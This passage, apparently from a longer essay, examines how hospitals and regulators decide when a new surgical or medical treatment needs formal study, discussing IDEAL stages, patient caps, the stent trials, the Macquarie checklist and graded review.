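| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor the effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits; assign responsibilities clearly |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let people influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
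| Justice | Leave vulnerable people out, protect them or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Van de Poel left out the medical requirement that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can weigh them without knowing fairly well what they are. This is consistent, but the condition that remains, a reasonable expectation of some benefit, is weak because almost any company can meet it for its product. Protection therefore has to come mainly from the conditions on monitoring, scaling up and stopping.

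In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes (2015), another Delft philosopher, doubts that introducing a technology is an experiment in the scientific sense. A scientist normally stands outside the system under study and controls its conditions. But a power grid includes companies, laws and operators who act for their own reasons, and several of them may try to redesign it from within, so nobody controls it from outside. Stopping the introduction may not undo social changes that have already happened. And if developers alter the technology along the way, it becomes unclear what they are learning about.

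Van de Poel can accept much of this. He says himself that such experiments have no clearly distinguishable experimenter, which is one reason he includes a condition about assigning responsibilities, and he expects people to learn by trial and error instead of by testing hypotheses. The point about alterations is harder to answer. He wants developers to adapt the technology as they go, but each significant change reduces the number of cases that bear on the current version. Developers could limit the problem by keeping each version fixed long enough to collect results, but that would expose more people to any fault they had already found.

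The philosopher Martin Peterson's more basic objection, which van de Poel summarizes in *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), is that the proposal replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with whether it is an acceptable experiment. *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, says the new question might be easier. It is easier in one respect, because nobody has to forecast a technology's effects over decades before allowing a small trial. But the 16 conditions can conflict, and van de Poel does not rank them. He regards each as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and does not want them used as a checklist.

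No institution had formally tested the approach when the textbook summary was written. In 2016, Philosophical Disquisitions doubted that the approach would catch on for digital products, where the market had mostly decided what was acceptable. It saw self-driving cars as the one exception and suspected that their developers were cautious because the dangers were so obvious.

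## The number of people exposed

Van de Poel advises developers to be deliberate about scaling up a technology while its risks are unknown. He treats the number of people exposed as something to control, which leaves open whether that number also affects how new the technology is.

### Scale and novelty

Exposing more people to an intervention does not make it newer. Doctors prescribe amoxicillin to millions of people every year, and it is still an old drug. An untried gene therapy is equally new whether one patient or a million are about to receive it. If anything, wide use makes a treatment less new, because each recorded case adds to what is known about it.

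The more people an intervention reaches, the more harm a mistake about its safety can do. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new drug kills one in 1,000 patients who take it. If 100 people take it, the expected number of deaths is 0.1 × 0.001 × 100, or 0.01. If a million people take it, the expected number is 100. Doctors know equally little about the drug in both cases, but a study that settled the question could prevent 10,000 times as many deaths in the second.

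Antibiotics are a harder case because one patient's course has almost no effect on the bacteria circulating in a city, but millions of courses breed resistant strains. Small trials provide no precedent for that, so mass use is new in a way a single prescription is not. However, it is new because it causes selection across a whole population of bacteria, which is a different mechanism with its own risks. The first three criteria already cover this, and the number of users matters only because it triggers the mechanism.

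A committee should use the number of people exposed to an intervention to decide how urgent a study is and how much to spend on it, not to decide whether the intervention is new. If it confused scale with novelty, it would demand new studies of every popular treatment, including proven ones, and might ignore a radical operation on a single patient.

Oversight schemes use the number of people exposed mainly because hospitals can easily count patients. An inventor and a committee may disagree for months about whether a mechanism is new, but they can quickly establish how many operations a surgeon has done. The count also roughly indicates how much surgeons have had the chance to learn and how hard it would be to get them to stop using the procedure.

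### The IDEAL stages

The best-known scheme of this kind is IDEAL, which grew out of meetings at Oxford between 2007 and 2009. It is named after five stages of a new operation: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. Hirst, Philippou and colleagues (2019) updated it in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* after surveying surgeons, trial specialists, ethicists and others. The table combines their account with the IDEAL Collaboration's *2019 Update of the IDEAL Framework*.

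| Stage | Patients | Surgeons | Study | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Idea | Fewer than ten | One, or a small team | Structured case reports | Hospital rules; research ethics approval for some planned operations |
| 2a. Development | A few tens | A few, usually in one hospital | Small cohort, with every case reported in order | Research ethics approval; independent monitoring desirable |
| 2b. Exploration | Often over 100 | Many, in several hospitals | Larger cohort or pilot trial | Research ethics approval; independent monitoring recommended |
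| 3. Assessment | Many | Many, in several hospitals | Randomized trial where feasible | Research ethics approval and independent monitoring |
| 4. Long-term study | All who are eligible | All who are eligible | Registry | None as research, though use of the data raises questions of consent |

The update also added a preclinical stage, in which researchers work with simulators, cadavers or animals. They should complete any study that could reveal an avoidable danger to the first patient.

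In the idea stage, surgeons operate on a few carefully chosen people, sometimes in an emergency. Hirst and colleagues want surgeons to register every first use, including failures, so that nobody repeats a harmful mistake. Surgeons may fear lawsuits if they do, so Hirst and colleagues suggest legal protection like that for investigations of transport accidents.

In the development stage, surgeons record when and why they change the technique. Two surgeons learning to remove the esophagus with a robot listed each patient's blood loss, operating time and complications, starting with their first robotic case, and marked every change of method.

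The exploration stage prepares for a randomized trial, or shows that one is not feasible. A study at 20 centers followed women with fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb. The women chose between having the womb removed, having the fibroids removed and having them treated with focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery differed too much between the treatments for doctors to have been in equipoise about them. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to find a difference. A trial could still answer the remaining question of how often the fibroids came back.

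The assessment stage compares the new operation with the best current treatment. Hirst and colleagues want this comparison done soon after the technique has settled and before it spreads. In the final stage, registries are used to detect rare or late harms, such as the failures of metal-on-metal hip implants. The update recommends starting registries much earlier, even as early as the first patient.

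The patient numbers in IDEAL describe its stages but do not define them. Development ends when surgeons no longer plan major changes, whether that takes 15 patients or 60. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, a review of studies that used IDEAL, found that most had about the expected number of patients, but one study whose researchers placed it in the idea stage had 37. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* lists surgeons' need to judge the stage in advance among the obstacles to using IDEAL, and reports that few researchers have adopted it.

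The model behind IDEAL's stages may also fit surgery poorly. According to BMJ Surgery IT's *Summary of IDEAL Framework and Recommendations 2019* (2023), IDEAL's full table sorts surgeons into "innovators", "early adopters" and an "early majority", terms that come from Everett Rogers's work on how innovations spread. In Rogers's model, adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. *Have We Made Progress in Identifying (Surgical) Innovation?* (Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues, 2019) points out that the model came from farming and works well for products like seed corn, which farmers adopt whole. An operation has many parts, and surgeons may keep altering them after it has spread, so a thousand cases in a registry could include several different operations.

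Under IDEAL, review becomes stricter as the number of patients rises through the first four stages, but research review stops once everyone eligible can have the operation. This makes sense if the number of patients matters only in relation to the evidence, since a thousand patients is a lot for an untested operation but very few for a proven one.

### How stents ran ahead of the evidence

The runaway diffusion that Earl warns of can happen even when each doctor acts responsibly. A doctor may be treating her own patient well when she offers him an untried treatment that is his best chance and that he has agreed to. If thousands of doctors copy her, they may harm many people, and the safeguards for her patient will have done little to protect theirs.

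Earl thinks this is more likely when a treatment starts as innovative practice, since doctors and patients tend to believe in new treatments and nothing in ordinary practice corrects this bias. Early successes then lead hospitals and patient groups to put money and political effort into the treatment. Small studies that look back at past cases can speed this up, even though they are often too weak to show whether the treatment works.

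His main example, stenting for stable coronary disease, was already widespread by the time of the COURAGE trial. Boden, O'Rourke and colleagues (2007), in *Optimal Medical Therapy with or without PCI for Stable Coronary Disease*, report that doctors in the United States performed more than a million stent procedures in 2004. About 85% of all procedures to open narrowed heart arteries were planned ones for stable disease, although guidelines recommended starting with drugs and lifestyle changes. Researchers had tested whether these procedures prevented heart attacks and deaths in fewer than 3,000 such patients, many of them treated before stents were common. If the 85% also holds for stents, doctors performed nearly 300 planned stent procedures in 2004 for each patient in those studies.

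COURAGE enrolled 2,287 patients at 50 centers in the United States and Canada between 1999 and 2004. After 4.6 years, an estimated 19.0% of those assigned to a procedure plus drugs had died or had a heart attack, compared with 18.5% of those assigned to drugs alone. The results do not rule out a modest effect, since they are compatible with anything from a 13% reduction in the rate of these events to a 27% increase.

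The popularity of stents also made recruitment harder. Of the 3,071 patients who met the entry criteria, 450 did not take part because their physician would not approve.

Later trials had mixed results. The ISCHEMIA trial of 2019 again found no significant reduction in major cardiovascular events, although The Hospitalist reports that fewer than a third of the American patients who have these procedures for stable disease would have qualified for it. In the trial that found stents no better than a placebo for chest pain, patients were taking a lot of medication for angina, the pain of a narrowed heart artery. Rajkumar, Foley and colleagues (2023), in *A Placebo-controlled Trial of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention for Stable Angina*, took 301 patients off these drugs, then gave about half of them stents and the rest a sham procedure under deep sedation. Twelve weeks later, 40% of the stent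 group were free of angina, compared with 15% of the placebo group.

So stents do help some patients with stable disease. The case still supports Earl's argument, because doctors had made stenting a common first treatment without knowing whether it prevented heart attacks and deaths. He reports that they have since been steadily abandoning it as a first treatment, but British records show slightly more planned procedures for stable angina in 2019 than in 2006.

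### Capping the number of patients

Some hospitals try to prevent runaway diffusion by limiting how many patients can have a new treatment outside research. The policies Earl cites set the cap between three and ten patients. Once a doctor reaches the cap, further patients can get the treatment only in an IRB-approved study. The International Society for Stem Cell Research similarly allows doctors to give unproven stem cell treatments to "at most a very small number of patients" outside a trial.

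A cap on the number of patients limits the damage while nobody understands the risks, and a hospital can enforce it without deciding how new the treatment is. It also makes doctors plan a study while they are still unsure whether the treatment works. Earl concedes that caps probably encourage early research. Requiring doctors to publish their results would be a gentler measure, but he warns that publication might lead others to adopt the treatment before anyone has tested it properly.

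He nevertheless rejects caps, for three reasons. First, no single number suits every treatment. If a surgeon has to start a trial after five cases, the trial may lead surgeons to abandon a good operation, as Earl thinks an early trial of the arterial switch could have done. A cap of 100 would prevent some of these premature trials, but research wouldn't start much sooner than it would without a cap.

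Second, some patients would lose a treatment they have good reason to want. They may not meet a study's entry criteria, or the study may be full. Earl imagines a patient who cannot attend appointments because he spends most of the year in the Alaskan wilderness. Studies with looser requirements could admit such people but would be less able to show whether the treatment works.

Third, a cap can prevent a doctor from offering what she reasonably believes is best for her patient, even if she has no money or equipment for a study.

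These objections are strong against a cap that works as a ban, but much weaker if reaching the cap only requires somebody to review the results and decide whether to continue.

Caps also have practical gaps. In the policies Earl describes, the limit no longer applies if the hospital adopts the treatment as its local standard of care. Marik's hospital adopted his sepsis mixture this way after three patients. Because each organization keeps its own count, 200 hospitals, each with a cap of ten, could treat 2,000 people before any of them had to start a study.

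Exposing only a few people to a treatment also does not make it safe. In *Knowing One's Way Around*, an editorial on Earl's article, Agich recalls the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini, who implanted tissue-engineered windpipes in eight patients, seven of whom died. Under a cap of ten patients, he could still have treated all eight. A good early record would not have proved much, since ten cases are too few to rule out a high complication rate.

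### Dual-deviation review

Earl proposes "dual-deviation review" instead. Before she starts, a doctor has to justify to expert colleagues or hospital officials both her departure from the best available care, which many policies already require her to explain, and her decision to give the treatment outside a research study. If she fails to convince them, the institution withholds its support and protection, and it can penalize a doctor who goes ahead without approval.

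Reviewers could accept several reasons for working outside research. The condition may be too rare to study, the technique may still be changing, or the doctor may have been unable to find money or partners. If a study is already running, the patient may be ineligible or may find taking part too burdensome. Reviewers would also check that treating people outside the study does not draw away the patients it needs.

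Earl anticipates the objection that so many exceptions would let runaway diffusion continue. He replies that nobody has good evidence of how often innovative practice leads to such diffusion, and that testing treatments too early might do more harm. He adds that respect for patients' choices can sometimes outweigh a risk to the wider population.

The weakness is that some of Earl's reasons apply no matter how many patients have been treated. A surgeon without funding for a trial could give the same excuse for her hundredth patient as for her first. Earl does suggest that reviewers might look again after a few patients, and setting a fixed number would ensure that they do. A hospital could require a new review after the fifth and twentieth patients, and expect better reasons each time. This would keep the main advantage of a cap without cutting off a patient who has no other option.

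The *American Journal of Bioethics* printed several replies alongside Earl's article. In one of them, *Let Us Not Take the Ethics Out of Innovative Practice*, Bunnik (2019) agrees that doctors who can run a good trial should do so, but thinks they should not need anyone's approval to treat an individual patient. Her example is Thomas Starzl, who attempted the first human liver transplant in 1963 on a three-year-old boy who would soon have died without one. Starzl had practiced on nearly 200 animals and sought a trusted colleague's advice, but the boy died. Bunnik argues that a doctor facing such a choice should consult widely and then take responsibility for the decision, because leaving it to a committee teaches doctors to focus on paperwork instead of ethics.

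Her argument is persuasive for Starzl's decision about one dying child. It doesn't cover runaway diffusion, in which each doctor may have thought carefully about their own patient but none is responsible for the total number of people exposed.

Haines, Savic and Carter, by contrast, object that Earl underestimates the dangers of innovative practice. They ask how reviewers could manage unknown risks and who would be liable for unexpected harm. Earl's reviewers would be guessing about the risks, but they could still judge whether a doctor has a good reason for not running a study, because that depends on facts she can show them.

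Agich's editorial summarizes other replies. Hunbyrd and Wynia want closer oversight when somebody stands to make a lot of money from a treatment. That would be a useful addition because profit also helps treatments spread. Das and McKneally describe a Toronto policy that puts the surgeon-in-chief and an innovation committee in charge instead of an IRB. Kahn and Mastroianni ask when special oversight should end, a question Earl's proposal does not settle.

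### A harm that strikes one person in 100,000

Even a large trial can miss a harm that becomes important at scale. Suppose a drug kills one user in 100,000, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 3,000 people in a trial dies from it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03

The researchers therefore have about a 97% chance of seeing no such death. If a million people later take the drug, the expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 / 100,000, or 10.

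| People who take the drug | Expected deaths | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.99% |

The drug is equally dangerous and equally new in every row. A trial would need about 300,000 people to find the harm reliably, so detecting it depends mostly on monitoring after approval.

Monitoring may also miss deaths caused by the drug. If they resemble deaths from a condition that kills one person in 10,000 over the same period, doctors would expect about 100 deaths among a million people without the drug and 110 with it. The first figure varies by about 10 through chance alone, so the extra deaths would be very hard to spot in the total. They would be easier to detect in a registry if they had an unusual feature, such as always occurring within a day of the first dose.

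How fast use grows also matters. Suppose 1,000 people start on a treatment in its first year, the total doubles every year, and a harm takes five years to appear. By the time the first patients fall ill, 32,000 people have had the treatment. If the total had grown by 1,000 a year instead, 6,000 people would have had it.

### Independent harms and shared faults

When harms are independent, the expected number grows in proportion to the number of users, and the total is fairly predictable. If 10 deaths are expected among a million users, the actual number will very probably be between 4 and 17. A health service can plan for a number in that range and weigh it against the benefits.

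A fault shared by all users can cause far more failures at once than independent faults, even when each user's risk is the same. If a million patients have implants that each independently have a one in 100,000 chance of failing, about 10 will fail. If there is instead a one in 100,000 chance that a design flaw makes every implant fail on the same day, each patient's risk is the same and the expected number of failures is still 10. But there will almost certainly be no failures, and otherwise there will be a million. Surgeons could easily replace 10 failed implants, but no health system could replace a million at once.

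A trial would find this flaw if the failure came early, because every implant in the trial would fail. It would miss a flaw that took longer to appear than the trial lasted, however many patients took part. It would also miss a fault that arose after it ended. In 1954, a field trial gave a polio vaccine to more than 400,000 American children and found it safe and effective. The next year, two batches made after the trial by one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, contained live virus. They amounted to about 120,000 doses and left 51 of the vaccinated children permanently paralyzed.

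Shared faults are a reason to introduce a treatment in stages and to avoid depending on one supplier or design. They are a particular concern for software, including AI models, because every copy can contain the same error.

### People who never chose the treatment

The contaminated vaccine also paralyzed 113 people who had not received it. They caught the virus from vaccinated children in their families and neighborhoods. Nobody had asked for their consent, and no doctor could have known in advance whom to ask.

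Patients can accept a risk only for themselves. Earl's case for leaving doctors room to innovate relies heavily on the autonomy of patients who understand the uncertainty and still want the treatment. He accepts that society may restrict their choice to protect others from serious harm, and uses this to explain why the FDA can keep untested drugs off the market. By his reasoning, the case for formal study is stronger when a treatment endangers other people.

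Some of this harm is not physical. Earl counts among those harmed the patients' families, the insurers and governments that pay for useless treatments, and other patients whose care that money could have bought. The harm is spread across so many people that those affected may never notice it, and they are therefore unlikely to demand a study.

For some treatments, the number of patients is a poor measure of exposure. A surgeon who transplants a pig's organ treats one person, but an unknown virus in the organ could spread to people the patient meets. US health authorities therefore recommend monitoring recipients for life and teaching them how to protect their close contacts. A cap of three patients would not limit how many people an infection could reach.

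## Combining the criteria in definitions and checklists

A hospital may use a single criterion, such as a cap on patient numbers. If it uses several, it has to decide whether a procedure needs review when it meets any one of them or only when it meets them all.

### All or any

Birchley and colleagues collect six published definitions of surgical innovation, which disagree on how to combine the criteria. Meyerson's covers only departures from standard surgery that are "both nonvalidated and major". Lee, who wrote about hip surgery in 2016, requires only one of five features: a different risk profile from standard practice, a need for new training, a different anatomical approach, a possible rise in cost, or outcomes that nobody has described. A hospital's switch to a more expensive stapler with a long safety record could count as an innovation under Lee's definition because of the cost, but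 not under Meyerson's, because the stapler is validated.

Reitsma and Moreno also accept any one of several features: a novel procedure, a significant modification of a standard technique, a new use for an established one, or a new combination of treatments.

Critics call the IDEAL definition too broad, even though it looks strict. It describes a new or modified operation that differs from accepted local practice, has outcomes nobody has described, and may entail risk to the patient. The last two conditions exclude very little because, strictly speaking, nobody has described the outcomes of a newly modified operation, and almost any operation may entail risk. The Royal College of Surgeons of England's *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019), a guide for surgeons, uses a looser wording from IDEAL that covers "new techniques, modified strategies, or innovative instruments".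 The guide acknowledges that nobody has made clear when a variation becomes an innovation.

The guide also reprints a definition from Macquarie University in Australia. The definition covers any technique or device that is entirely new, new to a part of the body, or new to a group of patients, such as children.

| Definition | Distance from precedent | New mechanism | Unknown risk | Exposure | Conditions needed |
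|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reitsma and Moreno | Yes | No | No | No | Any of four |
| IDEAL | Yes | No | Yes | No | All |
| Meyerson | Yes | No | Yes | No | Both |
| Macquarie | Yes | No | No | No | Any of six |
| Lee | Yes | No | Yes | No | Any of five |

None of the five mentions mechanism or exposure. Surgeons may feel less need for a separate test of mechanism than drug developers do, because they can often see how an operation works. IDEAL deals with exposure in its stages rather than in its definition.

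The Society of University Surgeons, an American body, issued a position statement on innovation in 2008. According to Birchley and colleagues, the statement treats a surgeon's spontaneous adjustments to unusual anatomy as routine variation. Richards, Cousins and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework* as an example of judging innovation by the evidence for safety and efficacy.

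The choice between "all" and "any" greatly affects how many operations a hospital reviews. Suppose its staff check for five features, and wrongly think each one is present in 5% of ordinary operations, independently of the others. If any one feature is enough, they will send 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of ordinary operations for review. If an operation must have two particular features, they will send only 0.25%. But they will also miss more radically new operations under the stricter rule. If they recognize each of the two features in 90% of these operations, again independently, they will find both in only 81%.

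An "any" rule is therefore better for deciding which operations deserve a quick look, and an "all" rule is better for deciding which ones need something as expensive as a trial.

### Six questions before an operation

The Macquarie definition grew out of interviews with 18 Australian surgeons. In *Identifying surgical innovation*, Rogers, Lotz and colleagues (2014) asked them to give examples of innovation and explain how they distinguished it from ordinary variation and from research. The surgeons had no uniform view, but they mentioned five features that set innovation apart from variation: newness, degree of change, level of risk, impact, and a need for formal processes. They did not agree on how innovation differs from research.

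The Macquarie team combined these answers with the published literature and with feedback from surgeons, other health professionals and policy makers. Besides the definition, they produced a checklist called the Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool. It has six yes-or-no questions about a planned operation:

| Question | Invented example of a "no" |
|---|---|
| Has this hospital used all the techniques, instruments and devices before? | The hospital's first operation with a surgical robot |
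| Has this surgeon used them all before? | A surgeon's first keyhole hernia repair |
| Do surgeons routinely use them for this condition? | A cancer probe used on a different type of cancer |
| In patients of this sex, where sex matters? | A pelvic implant tested only in women, used in a man |
| In patients of this age? | An adult heart device used in a child |
| In patients with the same other illnesses? | A long keyhole operation on someone with severe lung disease |

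A "no" to either of the top two questions may mean only that an established operation is new to the hospital or the surgeon. The Macquarie team calls this "introduction" rather than "innovation", but included it because a lack of local experience can also endanger patients. The hospital should then ask about training, supervision, resources, what the patient knows, and experience with the operation elsewhere.

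If the answer to any of the other four questions is no, the surgeon may be innovating. The hospital should then ask how much she knows about the likely outcomes, whether other surgeons would want to read about them, and whether the team needs special preparation. These follow-up questions roughly match the risk, impact and formal processes that surgeons mentioned in the interviews.

The checklist's wording leaves some gaps. A surgeon who combines two familiar operations for the first time can truthfully say that she and her hospital have used every technique before. But the Macquarie definition counts such combinations as innovations, such as mastectomy with breast reconstruction. It also counts a familiar technique applied to a new part of the body, but the checklist has no separate question about that.

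A larger gap is that repetition can turn every "no" into a "yes" without producing any evidence. A surgeon who had implanted 50 ASR XL hips in typical patients could have answered "yes" to all six questions. The checklist detects whether a treatment is new, but as Levine saw, a treatment can be untested even if it is not new.

### Testing the checklist

Blakely, Selwood and colleagues (2016), in *Macquarie Surgical Innovation Identification Tool (MSIIT)*, planned to test the checklist at one public and one private hospital in New South Wales. They would begin with interviews, focus groups and a survey to find out whether staff understood the questions and who should answer them. At least two members of each surgical team would then fill in the form separately for every operation, for six weeks or 100 operations, whichever came first. A single "no" would mark the operation as an innovation.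 The researchers would compare the two forms with each other, and compare the total number of innovations with the number the hospital had identified by its usual methods.

This design could show whether staff agree, but not whether they are right, since two nurses who share a mistaken idea of what is routine would agree perfectly. Blakely and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for identifying innovation.

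Macquarie University's *Supporting safer surgical research and innovation* reports that Westmead Hospital in Sydney piloted the tool in 2016 and 2017. The researchers presented a poster on the usability testing, *Is this a new procedure or a variation?* (2018), at a hospital congress in Brisbane, but they do not appear to have published full results. The Royal College of Surgeons of England included the checklist in its guide the following year, although it had barely been tested. Even a poor checklist mostly just wastes time, provided that hospitals do not take six "yes" answers as proof that an operation is safe.

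### What hospitals and researchers do now

Hospitals that write their own rules disagree even about extreme cases. For *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation* (2022), Cousins, Richards and colleagues asked 157 National Health Service organizations in England and Wales for their policies on new procedures and devices. They obtained 113 policies, 50 of which were past their planned review date. Twenty organizations said they had no policy.

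Of these policies, 109 explained when a hospital's own committee could approve a procedure, but only 34 explained when the surgeon should apply to a research ethics committee, the British equivalent of an IRB. Six let the local committee handle a procedure that nobody had performed anywhere, while seven sent the same case to a research ethics committee. For procedures with uncertain or changed outcomes, 28 policies relied on local approval and five called for research ethics approval. Two policies called for both.

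The most common triggers for local review were a first use in the organization (69 policies) and a first use by the clinician (67). Both are easy to check, but they measure local experience, not how far a technique departs from worldwide precedent. None of the policies defined an "established" technique or uncertain outcomes, and only two specified what level of evidence would be insufficient. Of the 42 that listed major modifications as a trigger for review, nine gave examples. One policy counted innovative treatment as research only if it involved gene therapy.

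Cousins and colleagues collected these policies in 2017 and 2018 but could not tell how closely hospitals followed them. They recommend that local committees approve only procedures with published evidence of safety and efficacy, and that the rest go through research review. This rule would be clear, but it depends on somebody recognizing that a procedure lacks the evidence.

Researchers who use IDEAL are not much more consistent. Richards and colleagues examined 48 papers that followed the framework. Nineteen reported an entirely new procedure, and another 19 reported a change to a single step. The papers used "innovation" at every stage without defining it, and some described the same procedure as new, modified and established. Of the 18 papers in the development stage, where IDEAL calls for research ethics approval, seven reported formal research approval, five reported local or institutional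 approval, and six either did not report any approval or said there had been none.

The reasons authors gave for choosing a stage are more encouraging. In 36 papers they cited the limits of the published evidence, and in 32 they cited unknown feasibility or safety. So although they used terms for newness loosely, they mostly chose a stage based on what was known about the procedure.

Small changes are the hardest to track. *Transparent oversight is key to safe surgical innovation* (Moura, 2025) summarizes an October 2025 article in the Royal College's *Bulletin*, which argues that entirely new procedures are rare and that most innovation consists of incremental changes to techniques, devices or the choice of patients. Failing to evaluate and monitor new or modified procedures has consequences that include injured patients, suspended surgeons and even criminal convictions. The article calls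 for a structured, transparent pathway to manage emerging practices.

Such a pathway needs a record of what has changed. In 2025, Olivier, Macefield and colleagues reviewed 104 IDEAL studies and found large differences and gaps in how researchers reported modifications. *Concise stakeholder-informed tool for reporting modifications to innovative surgical procedures and devices* (2026) describes how they drafted a ten-item checklist and revised it after interviews with 20 people, mostly clinicians and trial specialists, who wanted it to fit on one page. The final checklist, SMART, has seven items.

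Authors who use SMART describe the starting version of the procedure and which patients were eligible for it. They then report each change, why they made it, which patients it affected, and its advantages and disadvantages. If they changed nothing, they have to say so, because readers cannot otherwise tell a stable technique from a poorly reported one. Finally, they judge whether the procedure has settled. No one has yet tested SMART in an ongoing study, and it does not set a threshold for review, but a committee that wants to compare today's operation with the last validated version needs this kind of record.

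### Should regulators stop using the word "innovation"?

Birchley and colleagues originally set out to define "innovation" better, but they propose replacing the word in regulation with criteria for risk. They sorted what their sources said about innovation into five themes: purpose, place, process, product and the person who innovates. They found that each theme could include opposite views. For example, some authors treat innovation as research, and others as the alternative to it.

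The word "innovation" is so flexible that it is useful to anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny. Birchley and colleagues observe that American insurers will not pay for "experimental" treatment, while the British government encourages "innovation", so a surgeon has good reasons to prefer the second label, which also suggests progress. They would use the word mainly as rhetoric. In a later article that Richards and colleagues discuss, Ives and other members of Birchley's group propose classifying procedures by their known level of risk, based on an objective assessment of the evidence.

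They also make four criticisms of the Macquarie tool. One is that it explains "innovation" using "new", a near-synonym, so a surgeon could still ask whether something new is really an innovation. This is a fair criticism of a definition but matters less for the checklist, because its questions are about whether people have used an instrument before, which a surgeon can answer without a theory of newness.

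A more serious criticism is that every operation has familiar parts, which makes newness subjective and the checklist easy to evade. A surgeon can describe a changed operation as the old one with a small adjustment, much as a drug company can choose how generally to describe a mechanism. Hospital records can make this harder to do on the checklist's questions about past use, but they help less in deciding what is "routine".

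Birchley and colleagues also complain that the tool produces many false alarms, which the surgeon must then sort out. Blakely and colleagues had already written that the tool is meant to flag procedures that may need extra support, not to determine which ones are innovative. False alarms are acceptable for that purpose, as long as someone other than the surgeon can deal with them with little effort.

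The remaining criticism is that surgeons have conflicts of interest and should not judge their own work. That is right, but it applies equally to judgments of risk, because a surgeon who wants to avoid review can underestimate the danger of a change as easily as its newness.

Birchley and colleagues want rules for any change that leaves the risk profile uncertain. The best reply is that a hospital needs tests of both newness and risk, at different points. Finding the changes that leave risk uncertain would require assessing every change to every operation, and no hospital has the staff for that. Newness is a crude but easy way to choose which operations to assess. Once a committee is assessing an operation, the criteria for risk are much better, and the committee has little reason to argue about whether to call the operation an innovation.

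### A checklist that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a hospital plans 1,000 operations, of which 20 are radically new, and uses a checklist that correctly classifies 90% of the new operations and 90% of the ordinary ones. The 90% is invented, since nobody has measured the accuracy of such a checklist.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radically new | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ordinary | 98 | 882 | 980 |
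| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The checklist flags 18 of the 20 radically new operations. But it also flags 98 ordinary ones, so about 84% of its 116 flags are wrong. This is because ordinary operations are so common that the 10% wrongly flagged far outnumber the new ones. If only two operations in 1,000 were radically new, the checklist would flag about 102, and fewer than one in 50 of those flags would be right.

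A hospital with a single cut-off has to treat all 116 flagged operations alike. If every flag means a formal study, surgeons will have to write 98 unnecessary protocols, and they will probably soon learn to answer "yes" to every question. A stricter checklist would miss more radically new operations. If it were right about 99% of ordinary operations but only 60% of radically new ones, it would flag about 22 operations and miss eight radically new ones.

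Missing even two new operations matters, partly because the patients may not learn that their operation is new. The Royal College of Surgeons of England cites a survey in which around 80% of patients said that, for three techniques, they could not decide whether to have surgery without knowing if it would be the surgeon's first time performing it.

The example also shows why a small pilot provides little evidence about misses. If 2% of operations are radically new, a trial of 100 operations will include two on average and has a 13% chance of including none.

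### Graded review

The alternative to a single cut-off is to give every flagged operation a brief look and save the full review for those that still seem radical. Suppose a brief look by two colleagues takes an hour of staff time in total, and a full committee review, which decides whether to require a formal study, takes 20 hours. The colleagues might match the checklist, correctly classifying 90% of radically new operations and 90% of ordinary ones. Or they might send anything doubtful to full review, and so recognize 98% of the radically new operations but dismiss only 80% of the ordinary ones.

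| Arrangement | Full reviews | Radically new operations missed | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every flagged operation | 116 | 2.0 | 2,320 |
| Brief look first, right 90% of the time | 26 | 3.8 | 636 |
| Brief look first, passing on doubtful cases | 37 | 2.4 | 861 |

Either brief look saves the hospital well over half of the staff time. But each extra step can wrongly dismiss an operation that should have gone further, and colleagues who are only as accurate as the checklist nearly double the number of misses. The cautious version avoids most of these added misses but takes about 225 more hours. These figures assume that the colleagues' mistakes are unrelated to the checklist's. In practice, an ordinary operation that looks new on a form may also look new to the colleagues, in which case they would dismiss fewer false alarms.

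Gupta and colleagues propose a graded system with five levels, which they illustrate with example cases:

| Who reviews | Example |
|---|---|
| The surgeon alone | Moving the openings for keyhole gallbladder surgery in an adult whose organs are mirror-reversed |
| The department | A kidney transplant into an area badly scarred by radiation |
| A hospital ethics committee | A new approach to a tangle of brain vessels in a barely conscious patient who left no instructions |
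| A regional or national committee | Scar-free surgery at a program with financial ties to the maker of the instrument |
| An IRB | A comparison of keyhole and open lung surgery in patients with severe lung disease |

The level of review depends on the kind of problem. Colleagues in the department judge scientific questions, such as whether the benefits outweigh the risks. A committee that includes ethicists and lawyers handles problems with consent, vulnerable patients, fairness or conflicts of interest. This sends questions to people who can answer them, but it is a poor way to apply the novelty threshold. If a surgeon with no financial ties proposed a wholly untested and very dangerous operation to an alert, well-informed adult, only her own department might review it.

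A better scale would start with how uncertain the risks are and how bad the worst plausible outcome is, then use consent and conflicts of interest to raise the level of oversight. Repetition could raise it too. Birchley and colleagues mention a proposal by Schwartz that innovations should need oversight only when they are repeated. This proposal is too lenient for a dangerous first operation, but it makes sense for a small change that a surgeon has begun to make routinely.

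Graded review should also make surgeons more honest, because they have less reason to hide a "no" on the checklist if it takes an hour of colleagues' time instead of months of paperwork. There is some evidence that light review does not discourage surgeons. Gupta and colleagues report that the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto required a department chair's approval for new procedures and tracked their outcomes, and that many of its surgeons found the policy easy to use and said it encouraged them to innovate. However, these are the surgeons' own opinions and do not show that patients were safer.

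### Who should fill in the form

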